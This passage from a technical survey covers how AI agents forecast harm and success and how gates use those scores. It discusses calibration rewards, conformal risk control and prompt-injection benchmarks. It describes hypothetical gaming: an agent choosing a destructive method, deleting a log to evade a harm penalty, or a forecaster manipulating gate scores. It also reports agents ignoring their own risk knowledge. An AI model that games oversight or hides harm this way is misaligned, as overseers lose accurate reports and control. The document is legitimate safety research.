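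One version of the spread term also distorts the forecasts. It adds 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) to the reward for a forecast c, which moves the best report from the true probability p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. An agent that is certain to fail would therefore maximize its reward by reporting a 0.14 chance of success. This probably explains why the agent trained with this version had an ECE of 0.115, compared with 0.054 for one whose spread term rewarded distance from the group's average. If the same version were used for harm forecasts, the best report for a 2% risk would be 16%.

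To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara calculated AUROC for different kinds of comparison.

| Steps compared in ALFWorld | Untrained | Four trained agents | Clear improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 | 4 of 4 |
| Average forecasts of different tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 | 1 of 4 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 | None |
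| Attempts at the same task, same step number | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 | None |

Training made the agent better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, but no better at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. With its randomness turned off, the untrained agent always gave 0.50 as its first forecast. Training raised first-step AUROC from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, even though the agent had not yet received the result of any action.

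This can still help a person decide which tasks to supervise. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49%. But a gate has to compare actions within a task. If an agent is clearing disk space, knowing that such tasks often go wrong doesn't help it choose between two folders to delete.

Live training in TextWorld gave somewhat more promising results. Comparisons between attempts at the same task improved by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three, but did not improve over whole runs. It is unclear whether the calibration reward caused the improvement, even after comparison with a control that rewarded only readable numbers. In live WebShop runs, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to judge. Each version of the reward in ALFWorld had only one training run, so some of the differences between versions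 may be due to chance.

All of these forecasts are about task success, so training rewards an agent for being confident even when it completes the task by deleting a colleague's files.

### Forecasting events the model cannot change

The best evidence that Brier rewards work outside games and exams comes from news events. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses 72 websites to write daily questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. Each evening, an agent searches the web and gives a probability for each of 500 events due the next day. A day later, the system looks up what happened, calculates the reward −(q − y)² and updates the model.

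Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and ECE generally improved during training. The models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, formats they had not trained on, so they had probably learned more than how often the answer is "no". Some of their skill may come from copying prediction-market odds, which they could look up.

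Some outcomes are missing, as in recorded agent runs. The system could not find answers to about 36% of questions on the day after the forecast, so it dropped them.

This reward has no term for correctness, yet the models did not collapse as they did when Damani and colleagues used the Brier term alone. A model can make "my answer is correct" false by giving a wrong answer, but it can't change the temperature in Dallas. An agent's harm forecasts are more like forecasts about its own answers, because the agent chooses the action whose consequences it predicts.

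### When the forecaster also chooses the action

Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for finishing a task and subtracts (q − H)², where q is its forecast of harm and H is 1 if harm occurs. The agent has to move a customer database. A careful method has a 10% chance of losing records, while a quick one is certain to lose some. Both finish the task.

An honest forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − p). The careful method therefore has an expected penalty of 0.09, for a total of 0.91, and the quick method has none, for a total of 1. The agent earns the most by choosing the quick method, which destroys records, and correctly forecasting that it will, so its harm scores would be perfectly calibrated.

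Economists have long known about this kind of incentive. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warned that a prediction market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism, and one on a product launch could encourage sabotage. They also worked out which proper scoring rules avoid the problem. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied people who forecast their own behavior and proved that under a strictly proper rule the best declaration is self-fulfilling, because a person who then maximizes her payoff will act with the probabilities she declared.

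The simplest repair is to charge for the harm itself. If harm costs C and the Brier penalty has a weight of w, an honest agent expects to lose

C × p + w × p(1 − p)

This increases over the whole range of p only if C ≥ w, which is also the condition that makes RLCR safe. The table shows the expected loss with w = 1.

| True risk of harm | No harm cost | C = 0.5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
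| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

With a harm penalty of 0.5, the agent correctly chooses the careful method in the database example, but it would still choose an action certain to cause harm over one with a 90% risk of harm. A penalty of 1 removes that incentive too.

Hathidara's reward has the right form for forecasts of success because it rewards success as well as the forecast. If a developer adapted it to harm by changing only the label in the Brier term, the agent would still be rewarded for finishing the task, but it would not be penalized for causing predictable harm.

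Penalizing the agent for harm leaves a smaller distortion. At low risks p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the agent behaves as if the penalty for harm were C + w instead of C. When w equals C, the agent treats small risks as twice as bad as the developer intended and may refuse useful work. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a way to avoid this. The developer rewards the agent for the value of what it does, harm included, and adds a proper score so small that it can never change which action is best. To do this, the developer must know the smallest difference in value between any two actions, and the agent may learn very little about rare harms from such a small forecasting reward.

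A penalty for harm also applies only to harm that someone documents. An agent that forecasts no harm and deletes the log after losing the records would avoid both this penalty and the one for an inaccurate forecast.

The other option is to assign the forecasting to a model that takes no actions. This model can't alter p, so the p(1 − p) part of its penalty is fixed and it minimizes the penalty by reporting honestly, as with the weather in Dallas. The forecaster may lose some information about the agent's plans, but that loss need not be large. In the ConfTuner experiments, a small model trained to judge GPT-4o's answers was better calibrated than GPT-4o itself. PPO training already includes such a forecaster, a second network called the critic that predicts the reward the model will earn. Wu and colleagues found that the critic's prediction was a strong baseline for confidence.

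A separate forecaster still influences events if a gate acts on its scores. Suppose the gate blocks every action scored 0.005 or higher, and the developer records blocked actions as harmless. If an action has a true risk of 0.3 and the forecaster reports 0.3, the gate blocks the action, no harm follows, and the forecaster receives a penalty of 0.09. Reporting 0.005 also gets the action blocked, but the penalty is only 0.000025. If the true risk is 0.004, an honest report lets the action run and brings an average penalty of 0.004, so reporting 0.005 is again better for the forecaster. It would minimize its total penalty by giving nearly every action a score of exactly 0.005.

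*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules do not stop forecasters from manipulating events that their predictions can influence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that, for such events, the highest-scoring report generally differs from the forecaster's belief. A developer can prevent forecasts from affecting outcomes by scoring them only on actions that run regardless of the harm probability the agent reports, for example in an isolated copy of the system.

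Another option is to make forecasters compete. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* considers a forecaster who predicts the results of several actions before someone else picks one. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains by steering the choice towards the most predictable action, even if a less predictable one is better. Hudson shows that this incentive disappears when several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. For example, if two equally informed forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's, honest reports give both an average of zero whichever action is chosen, so neither has a reason to favor an action because its harm is predictable.

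## The case for controlling decisions instead of trusting the probability

Recalibration, outcome training and calibration rewards are all meant to make a score match the chance of harm. Some researchers think this is the wrong target. An operator cares about which actions run and how much damage they do, and the score only sorts actions into those that run and those that wait for a check. On this view, a developer should measure the harm caused by actions that run without a check and set the threshold to limit it, whether or not the scores match the true chance of harm.

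The informative scorer in the earlier table gave 0.001 to 500 harmless actions and 0.039 to the other 500, which included all twenty harms. Multiplying its scores by 20 gives 0.02 and 0.78, which raises its ECE from 0 to 0.38. With the new scores, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 sends the same 500 actions to a human as before, at the same cost of 2,500 dollars, so good decisions don't require calibrated scores. Calibration isn't enough for good decisions either, since the constant scorer was perfectly calibrated and a human still had to check every action.

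### When recalibration leaves every decision the same

Suppose a gate runs an action if its score s is at most τ. For any strictly increasing correction g, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling with a positive slope,

s ≤ τ exactly when g(s) ≤ g(τ)

Any gate on the raw scores therefore has an equivalent gate on the corrected scores that lets the same actions run. For example, the Platt correction that turned a raw score of 0.80 into 0.35 also turns a raw threshold of 0.80 into 0.35. If a developer tries every threshold on the same labeled actions and keeps the one with the lowest loss, the chosen gate will run the same actions whether the developer uses raw or corrected scores.

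Isotonic regression is slightly different because it gives the same score to some actions whose raw scores differ. Every gate on its output still blocks the same actions as some gate on the raw scores. But some gates on the raw scores can't be reproduced on its output, because no threshold can separate two actions that now share a score.

The equivalence fails if the threshold stays at the same number. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Three models answered questions that require combining several facts. Each model gave an answer and a stated confidence before seeing any evidence, and again after each of three batches of passages. A controller then replayed these stored answers. It returned an answer once the confidence reached 0.7 and otherwise moved on to the next batch. If the confidence was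 still below 0.7 after the third batch, it gave no answer. One replay used the raw confidence and the other used confidence corrected by isotonic regression, so only the scores differed. These scores concern whether an answer is correct, not whether an action is harmful.

| Model and question set | Answered: raw → corrected | Correct when answered: raw → corrected | Correct overall: raw → corrected |
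|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 100% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 83.1% | 42.1% → 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 70.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 60.9% → 75.9% |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | 15.9% → 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 91.4% → 36.0% | 49.9% → 80.3% | 45.6% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 95.4% → 65.3% | 43.7% → 59.5% | 41.7% → 38.8% |

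Recalibration made the returned answers more accurate in every row, but on MuSiQue the controller withheld so many answers that it got fewer questions right overall. These changes are equivalent to using a stricter threshold on raw confidence. Because the same correction applied at every stage, a controller using raw confidence would have behaved identically with its threshold set to the value at which the corrected confidence crosses 0.7.

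The corrected confidence was also sometimes poorly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.7, at least 70% of returned answers should be correct, but the share was well below that for Mistral and Qwen on MuSiQue. Chhikara had fitted the correction on answers given without evidence, pooling both question sets. After three batches of passages, the corrected confidence had a higher ECE than the raw confidence for all three models.

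One controller ignored confidence, always read all three batches and always answered. In all six rows, it got more questions right than either version. Confidence in the current answer doesn't show whether more evidence would improve that answer, and similarly, a harm score doesn't show whether a human check would catch the problem.

### When the scale of the score matters

Tuning a threshold on labeled actions works for one gate with one set of costs. If a check costs 5 dollars, the right threshold is 0.1 for an action that could cost 50 dollars and 0.00005 for one that could cost 100,000 dollars. Tuning a separate threshold for each possible cost would require many labeled harms. With a calibrated probability, the developer can calculate the threshold for each action from its costs.

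The scale also matters when one reviewer covers several agents. Suppose that actions scored 0.2 by one agent cause harm 2% of the time, while actions scored 0.1 by another cause harm 10% of the time. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores will check the less harmful actions first. Even if each agent ranks its own actions perfectly, the merged list will be in the right order only after each agent's scores are corrected separately.

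Combining miscalibrated scores over steps can also rank runs in the wrong order. Suppose one run has a single risky step scored 0.3 and another has twenty steps scored 0.02 each. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − Π(1 − score), which gives 0.30 for the first run and 0.33 for the second. But if the scores match outcomes only after Platt scaling doubles their logits, the first run's risk is 0.155 and the second's is only 0.008. No threshold on the combined raw scores can then flag the first run without also flagging the second.

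### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee about the harm that gets through. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it for general prediction problems, such as finding tumors in images. To apply it to an agent, a developer takes n labeled actions and chooses a budget α, the largest acceptable share of proposed actions that are harmful and still run. The threshold is the highest τ for which

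(number of harmful labeled actions with scores up to τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the developer has 199 labeled actions and a budget of 2%. Eight of the actions are harmful, with scores of 0.04, 0.11, 0.19, 0.26, 0.41, 0.58, 0.77 and 0.93.

| Threshold | Harmful labeled actions that would run | Left side of the rule | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 2/200 = 1.0% | Yes |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3/200 = 1.5% | Yes |
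| 0.25 | 3 | 4/200 = 2.0% | Yes |
| 0.30 | 4 | 5/200 = 2.5% | No |

The gate can therefore run every action that scores below 0.26, the score of the fourth harmful action. Because the method never uses a score as a probability, dividing all the scores by ten would just move this limit to 0.026.

The extra 1 in the rule allows for the next action, whose label nobody knows yet. That action gets through and does harm only if it is one of the four lowest-scoring harmful actions among all 200, counting itself. If it is equally likely to be any of the 200, the chance is 4/200, exactly the budget.

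This 2% is an average over both the next action and the possible sets of 199 labeled actions, so a particular set can produce a threshold that is too high. If about 4% of proposals are harmful, the true share of proposals that are harmful and still run will exceed 2% for about 44% of such sets and 3% for about 15%. To be 95% sure of staying under 2%, the developer would have to set the threshold below 0.04, so that none of the eight known harmful actions would run.

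Because of the extra 1, the smallest budget the rule can meet with n labeled actions is 1/(n + 1). A budget of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 labeled actions, and with exactly 999 the gate must block every known harm among them.

The assumption that the new action is equally likely to be any of the 200 is called exchangeability. More precisely, every ordering of the labeled cases and the new one must be equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this, but successive actions in a run usually don't. For example, an agent that obeys a malicious instruction on a web page may take ten harmful actions in a row. New tools or a new type of user can also break exchangeability, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

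A gate can also make live runs differ from recorded ones by changing what the agent does next. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) proves that replaying recorded runs gives the same result as live use if the gate has no effect on the agent until it rejects an action, and the rejection ends the run. If the gate instead sends a warning and lets the agent try again, the developer needs new recordings made with those warnings in place.

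The measure of harm being limited must also never fall as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the true risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The share of harmful actions among *those that run* doesn't meet the condition. For example, a strict gate might let ten actions run, one of them harmful, while a looser gate lets a hundred run, two of them harmful, so the share falls from 10% to 2%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to measures that can fall as well as rise.

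Other methods aim for a guarantee that holds at every point in a stream of decisions instead of on average. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests one on medical questions, counting a failure when the model returns an answer that fails verification. With a failure limit of 30%, the method acted on 90.9% of questions, and its running failure rate never exceeded the limit in 20 trials. With limits of 20% and 25%, both below the model's average failure rate, it did not act.

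### A budget for phone actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a gate for agents that operate a phone, is the closest application to a harm probability score. Its Guardian model was trained to score each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, using labels based on what was visible at that step, not on what happened later. Training gave harmful examples extra weight, which pushes the scores above the true probabilities. This would be a serious fault if the scores were used as probabilities, but the conformal step compensates by setting a higher threshold. Feng and colleagues say their guarantee holds "regardless of the model's raw calibration quality".

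They also say that a 1% budget means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But their formula, like the rule above, counts harmful actions as a share of all *proposed* actions. If the gate runs only a tenth of proposals, up to 10% of the actions that run could be harmful under a 1% budget.

On 150 harmful phone tasks written by people, CORA handled the task correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the same agent without it. It also intervened unnecessarily more often (19.2% compared with 1.6%). The reported harm rate was slightly higher with CORA (4.4% compared with 3.6%), although the macro-averaged rate was lower (5.3% compared with 6.4%). On 150 harmless tasks, unnecessary interventions fell to 0.4%. These tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the formal guarantee didn't cover them.

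### Choosing what the budget covers

A guarantee about single actions can still leave a high risk of harm over a whole run, since one leak in a run of fifty actions is a rate of only 2%. Yu and colleagues showed this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which web pages, emails and other tool results may contain malicious instructions. They took 984 recorded runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter models and first limited the number of harmful events per executed action. The rate per action stayed below its budget, but in three of the four combinations of model and budget they report, the share of runs with harm was the same as with no gate (13.3% in two and 22.5% in the third).

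One solution treats each whole run as a single unit. For each candidate threshold, the developer replays every recorded run up to the first action the gate would reject and checks whether any harm has occurred by then. Conformal risk control then limits the average share of runs with harm to a set budget. The average stayed within budget, but under the strictest budgets the gate stopped almost every run.

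Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply the same idea to agents that look up documents, call tools and write an answer. Their method scores each step, combines the scores with the formula 1 − Π(1 − score), and accepts a run if the result is below a conformal threshold. The guarantee requires exchangeability only between complete runs, so steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. The combined score also doesn't have to be a correct probability. If it ranks runs badly, the threshold becomes stricter and the system intervenes more often.

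Opoku and Banahene tested this on a question-answering system with simple programmed tools, after making both retrieval and tool use harder. They counted a run as a failure if its evidence, tool result or answer was wrong, so the test did not measure harm. The target was for at most 8% of runs to fail and still be accepted. A threshold based only on the final answer let through 35.5%, because a confident answer can rest on the wrong document. ToolChain-CRC let through 5.5%, mostly because it intervened in 86.4% of runs and accepted only the other 13.6%. The paper defines the 5.5% as a share of all runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed.

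*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead sets budgets for the parts of a single tool call. An email from an outsider may reasonably influence the text of a reply but should not determine who receives it. The researchers therefore sort arguments into roles, such as targets (recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content, and give each role its own threshold and budget. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes an argument against the user's wishes and the gate lets the change through.

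A single budget for all arguments can hide violations in a rare role. About 12% of the arguments in the data were targets, so if every violation involved a target, a 1% overall budget would allow about 8% of targets (1%/0.12) to be wrong. One test on InjecAgent, a benchmark of similar attacks, came close to this worst case. Only 2.9% of all arguments were violations, but the gate let through every attacked target.

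Setting a separate budget for each type of argument requires separate calibration data for each type. Each model had between 145 and 531 labeled targets, enough for a 1% budget, but never more than 22 credentials. The smallest budget the credentials could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore had to pool credentials with targets and commands, so their guarantee covers the group but not credentials alone, which may be the arguments an operator most wants to protect.

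The next table gives averages over six models. The fixed-threshold gate imitates PACT, a system that traces where each argument came from. Task completion is calculated as if the gate rejects any call with a flagged argument.

| Gate | Attacks that got through | Tasks completed | Harmless arguments changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold, PACT-inspired | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
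| Conformal, one budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Conformal, budget for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

Stopping the last 2.1% of attacks meant losing almost two-thirds of the tasks that the agent completed with the fixed-threshold gate. Restoring a flagged argument to its trusted value, instead of rejecting the call, narrowed the gap in task completion to 25.2% against 32.3%.

Conformal control can keep violations low even with a poor score, but only by stopping most of the agent's work. The score in these tests compares an argument's similarity to untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. Its AUROC for targets is only 0.71, yet the violation rate stayed within budget. When the attacker's exact wording no longer appeared in the text, a version of the score fell to an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than guessing. After the researchers refitted the threshold on attacks of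 that kind, violations stayed below 0.1%, but the gate changed or blocked 84% of harmless arguments.

### Forecasts that agents do not use

Supporters of controlling decisions also point out that a good forecast is useless if the agent ignores it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models from 2023 to 2025 three tests based on the same 328 risky situations. In one situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. When given a general description of the situation and asked whether the action was risky, every model answered "yes" more than 98% of the time. The models recognized the risk in 60.3% to 88.4% of cases when shown the actual record of the run, but acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases when they had to take the next step themselves.

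Two features of the tests exaggerate the gap. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100%. The researchers also selected the situations because agents had already acted badly in them, which made failure in the third test more likely. Even so, the difference between recognizing a risk and avoiding it is too large to dismiss. The more capable models tested did not have a smaller gap.

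Zhao and colleagues tested using a second language-model call to predict the consequences of an agent's next action. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent received no predictions. In the second, it could request a prediction but didn't have to act on it. In the third, a gate checked each eligible action and sent rejected ones back for revision. The table shows average scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style digital tasks. Safety measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, files and information. Completion gives partial credit for partly finished tasks.

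| Agent | Safety: none / advice / gate | Completion: none / advice / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Advice alone made two of the four agents less safe. They asked for it in only 25% to 47% of runs. Agents usually changed their next action after a consultation, but they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20% of the cases counted. In some runs, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to do what it had already planned.

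The gate improved safety for all four agents on these tasks, though it used 6.3 times as many tokens as making no prediction. It did worse on household tasks. The share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but it fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and fell slightly for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra.

The predictions were part of the problem, since several models missed more risks when predicting further ahead. A gate that relies on these predictions will catch an agent about to publish private data but may not stop it from collecting the data three steps earlier.

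Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the predictions by removing the explanation, garbling it, or replacing it with filler or irrelevant text. With Qwen3.5-27B, irrelevant text raised safety from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM showed a similar pattern, but Gemini's safety and completion both fell. Safety gains that remain after the explanation is corrupted can't come from the agent understanding the forecast, and most likely come from the gate stopping actions.

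### Why a cost-based rule still needs a probability

People who want calibrated probabilities reply that these experiments show forecasts being used badly, and that this is no argument against having good forecasts. In the corruption tests, the versions with altered or missing explanations all kept the original yes-or-no judgment of risk, and the gate acted on that judgment. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the judgment as well, Qwen's completion score fell to 13.7, and its safety score rose to 90.1 because an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules. Whether the gate stopped the right actions therefore depended heavily on the content of the forecast.

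The researchers also replaced the predictions with the results of trying each action in an isolated copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. Qwen's and GLM's safety scores did not improve, so accurate forecasts of the next action's results are not enough to make every agent safer.

Tang and colleagues also found a way to use knowledge that their agents had but did not use when acting. They had the same model act as a separate checker, which read a general description of the proposed action and could send it back with criticism. This raised the average share of safe outcomes across eight models from 14.0% to 69.3%, while telling the agents to be careful raised it only to 45.3%. The models already had much of the information needed for a useful risk forecast, but that information had to reach a component that could stop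 the action.

The deeper objection to controlling decisions alone is that it doesn't determine how much harm to allow. A 2% limit may be far too strict for misfiled notes and far too loose for bank transfers. Chhikara recommends choosing thresholds by weighing errors against costs, and MICE's tool-calling tests followed the same logic. Doing this for each action requires a probability, not just a ranking.

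Conformal risk control can limit expected cost instead of the number of harms, but it needs many labeled actions to guarantee a low limit when a single harm can be expensive. The extra 1 in the rule becomes the largest possible loss. If that loss is $1,000 and the developer has 199 labeled actions, the lowest limit on average loss the method can guarantee is $1,000/200, or $5 per action. In the earlier example, having a human check every action costs the same. Guaranteeing a limit of 50 cents per action would take at least 1,999 labeled actions.

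A developer can combine the two approaches by recalibrating the scores, multiplying each by the severity of the harm, and using conformal risk control to set a threshold on the product. If the recalibration is wrong, the guarantee still holds for exchangeable cases, but the error causes unnecessary checks.

Zhao and colleagues recorded a household run that shows the problem with treating a gate's score as an arbitrary number. An agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the strip could not be switched off in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor scored the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed it. If 0.45 had been a calibrated probability of an electrical accident, almost any weighing of the potential harm against the benefit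 of pouring the water would have led the gate to block the action.

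## Whether token probabilities or stated numbers follow outcomes better

Every approach so far starts from a raw score, which a developer can read from a model's token probabilities or get by asking the model to state a number. Token probabilities vary continuously, which gives a fitted correction many distinct values to adjust. But some interfaces hide them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, could not test them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Amazon's Bedrock service does not return them. Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also distort token probabilities. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, gave this as a reason for having agents state their confidence at each step instead.

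Any language model that can write can state a number, but it may give much the same number however likely it is to be right. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models on two sets of questions. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, yet the median stated confidence was always between 0.80 and 1.00. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to the confidence that all the models tended to state.

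Researchers can compare token probabilities and stated numbers by how well calibrated they are as given, how well they rank cases, or how well they perform after a fitted correction. The signal that does better on one of these measures can do worse on another.

### Incomes in census data

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) compared token probabilities with stated numbers on real outcomes. They gave 17 language models short descriptions of people from a US census survey and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About 37% of the people did. Two people with the same description can have different incomes, so the right answer is often a middling probability. In this respect, the task resembles predicting harm more than an exam question does.

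To get the token score, the researchers had each model choose between options A and B, then averaged the renormalized probabilities over both orders of the options. To get the stated score, they asked for a probability between 0 and 1 and took the most likely digit at each of two positions. Eight models were base models, trained only to predict text, and nine were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests.

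| Model | ECE: token | ECE: stated | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mean of 8 base models | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
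| Mean of 9 tuned models | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Instruction tuning pushed the token scores to extremes. The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B went from underconfident by 0.07 on average to overconfident by 0.22, with no change in AUROC. Asking for a number instead lowered ECE for eight of the nine tuned models, but it also lowered AUROC for eight of them. (Two small Gemma models called almost everyone a high earner. Without them, the tuned models' mean ECE is 0.23 for token scores and 0.16 for stated ones.)

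The main problem with the token scores here seems to be their scale. The tuned Llama's token scores have a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.23 it would get by giving everyone a score of 0.37. A logistic regression fitted to the census data has an AUROC of 0.79, so it ranks people less well than Llama does, but its scores are calibrated and its Brier score is 0.18. Fitting a correction to Llama's scores would therefore probably remove most of its disadvantage.

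### Coding agents that forecast their own success

In later work on agents, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. A second copy of the same model stated the probability that the attempt would succeed. Before the run, it could read the code but not execute it. During the run, it saw the work so far at three checkpoints, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In another version, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

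| Model and success rate | Forecast made | Mean forecast | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After a bug search | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After a bug search | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
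| | After a bug search | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The gap between 77% predicted and 22% achieved, mentioned earlier, comes from Gemini's forecasts after the run. Seeing the patch did not help any of the three models rank the attempts, and their AUROCs were all slightly lower than before the run. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be chance (the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC of 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75). One case suggests how reading a patch can make a forecast worse. Before a run meant to add a dark-mode setting to a browser, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to guess the setting's exact name. After reading a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

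Forecasts fell during 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but they fell about as much when the agent was succeeding as when it was failing. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the last, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. The ECE improved because GPT's average forecast fell to 47%, closer to its success rate.

The bug search gave each model its lowest ECE after a run, at more than twice the cost. It lowered GPT's forecasts by almost the same amount for patches that passed (0.11) and patches that failed (0.12), so it added no useful information. Platt scaling of the ordinary forecasts gave a far lower ECE of 0.01. The bug search lowered the other two models' forecasts more for failing patches than for passing ones (0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini, and 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude). These differences would mean that the search added information, but neither is statistically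 clear.

GPT's corrected forecasts had an ECE of 0.01 but an AUROC of only 0.58, so they cannot have been much better than answering 35%, its success rate, every time. Always forecasting each model's success rate would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models, better than their best raw forecasts (0.31, 0.51 and 0.26). The study measured task success rather than harm, and it did not measure token probabilities, which might have been no better.

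### The same answers scored both ways

A fair comparison has to use the same answers for both measures. Kim and Kang (2026) did this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* for five open models on four sets of questions. Each model gave an answer and stated its confidence. Kim and Kang then computed the average probability of the answer's tokens after the question alone, and again after the prompt that had produced the answer.

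The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Average ECE hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because the scores went from too low to too high, but average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, so it ranked the answers better than the token score did after the bare question, but worse than the token score did after the original prompt. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt clearly changed which signal was better. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, so developers should measure token probabilities under the exact prompt that the agent will use.

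Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models gave correct answers 0.056 more confidence on average than plausible wrong ones. On one set of trivia questions, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 0.114. If harm scores behave the same way, a checker's number could depend more on how an agent words a command than on what the command does.

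*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine models that reason at length before answering, in 36 combinations of model and question set. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B sort texts into categories. Every score in the table except the census one is confidence that an answer or label is correct.

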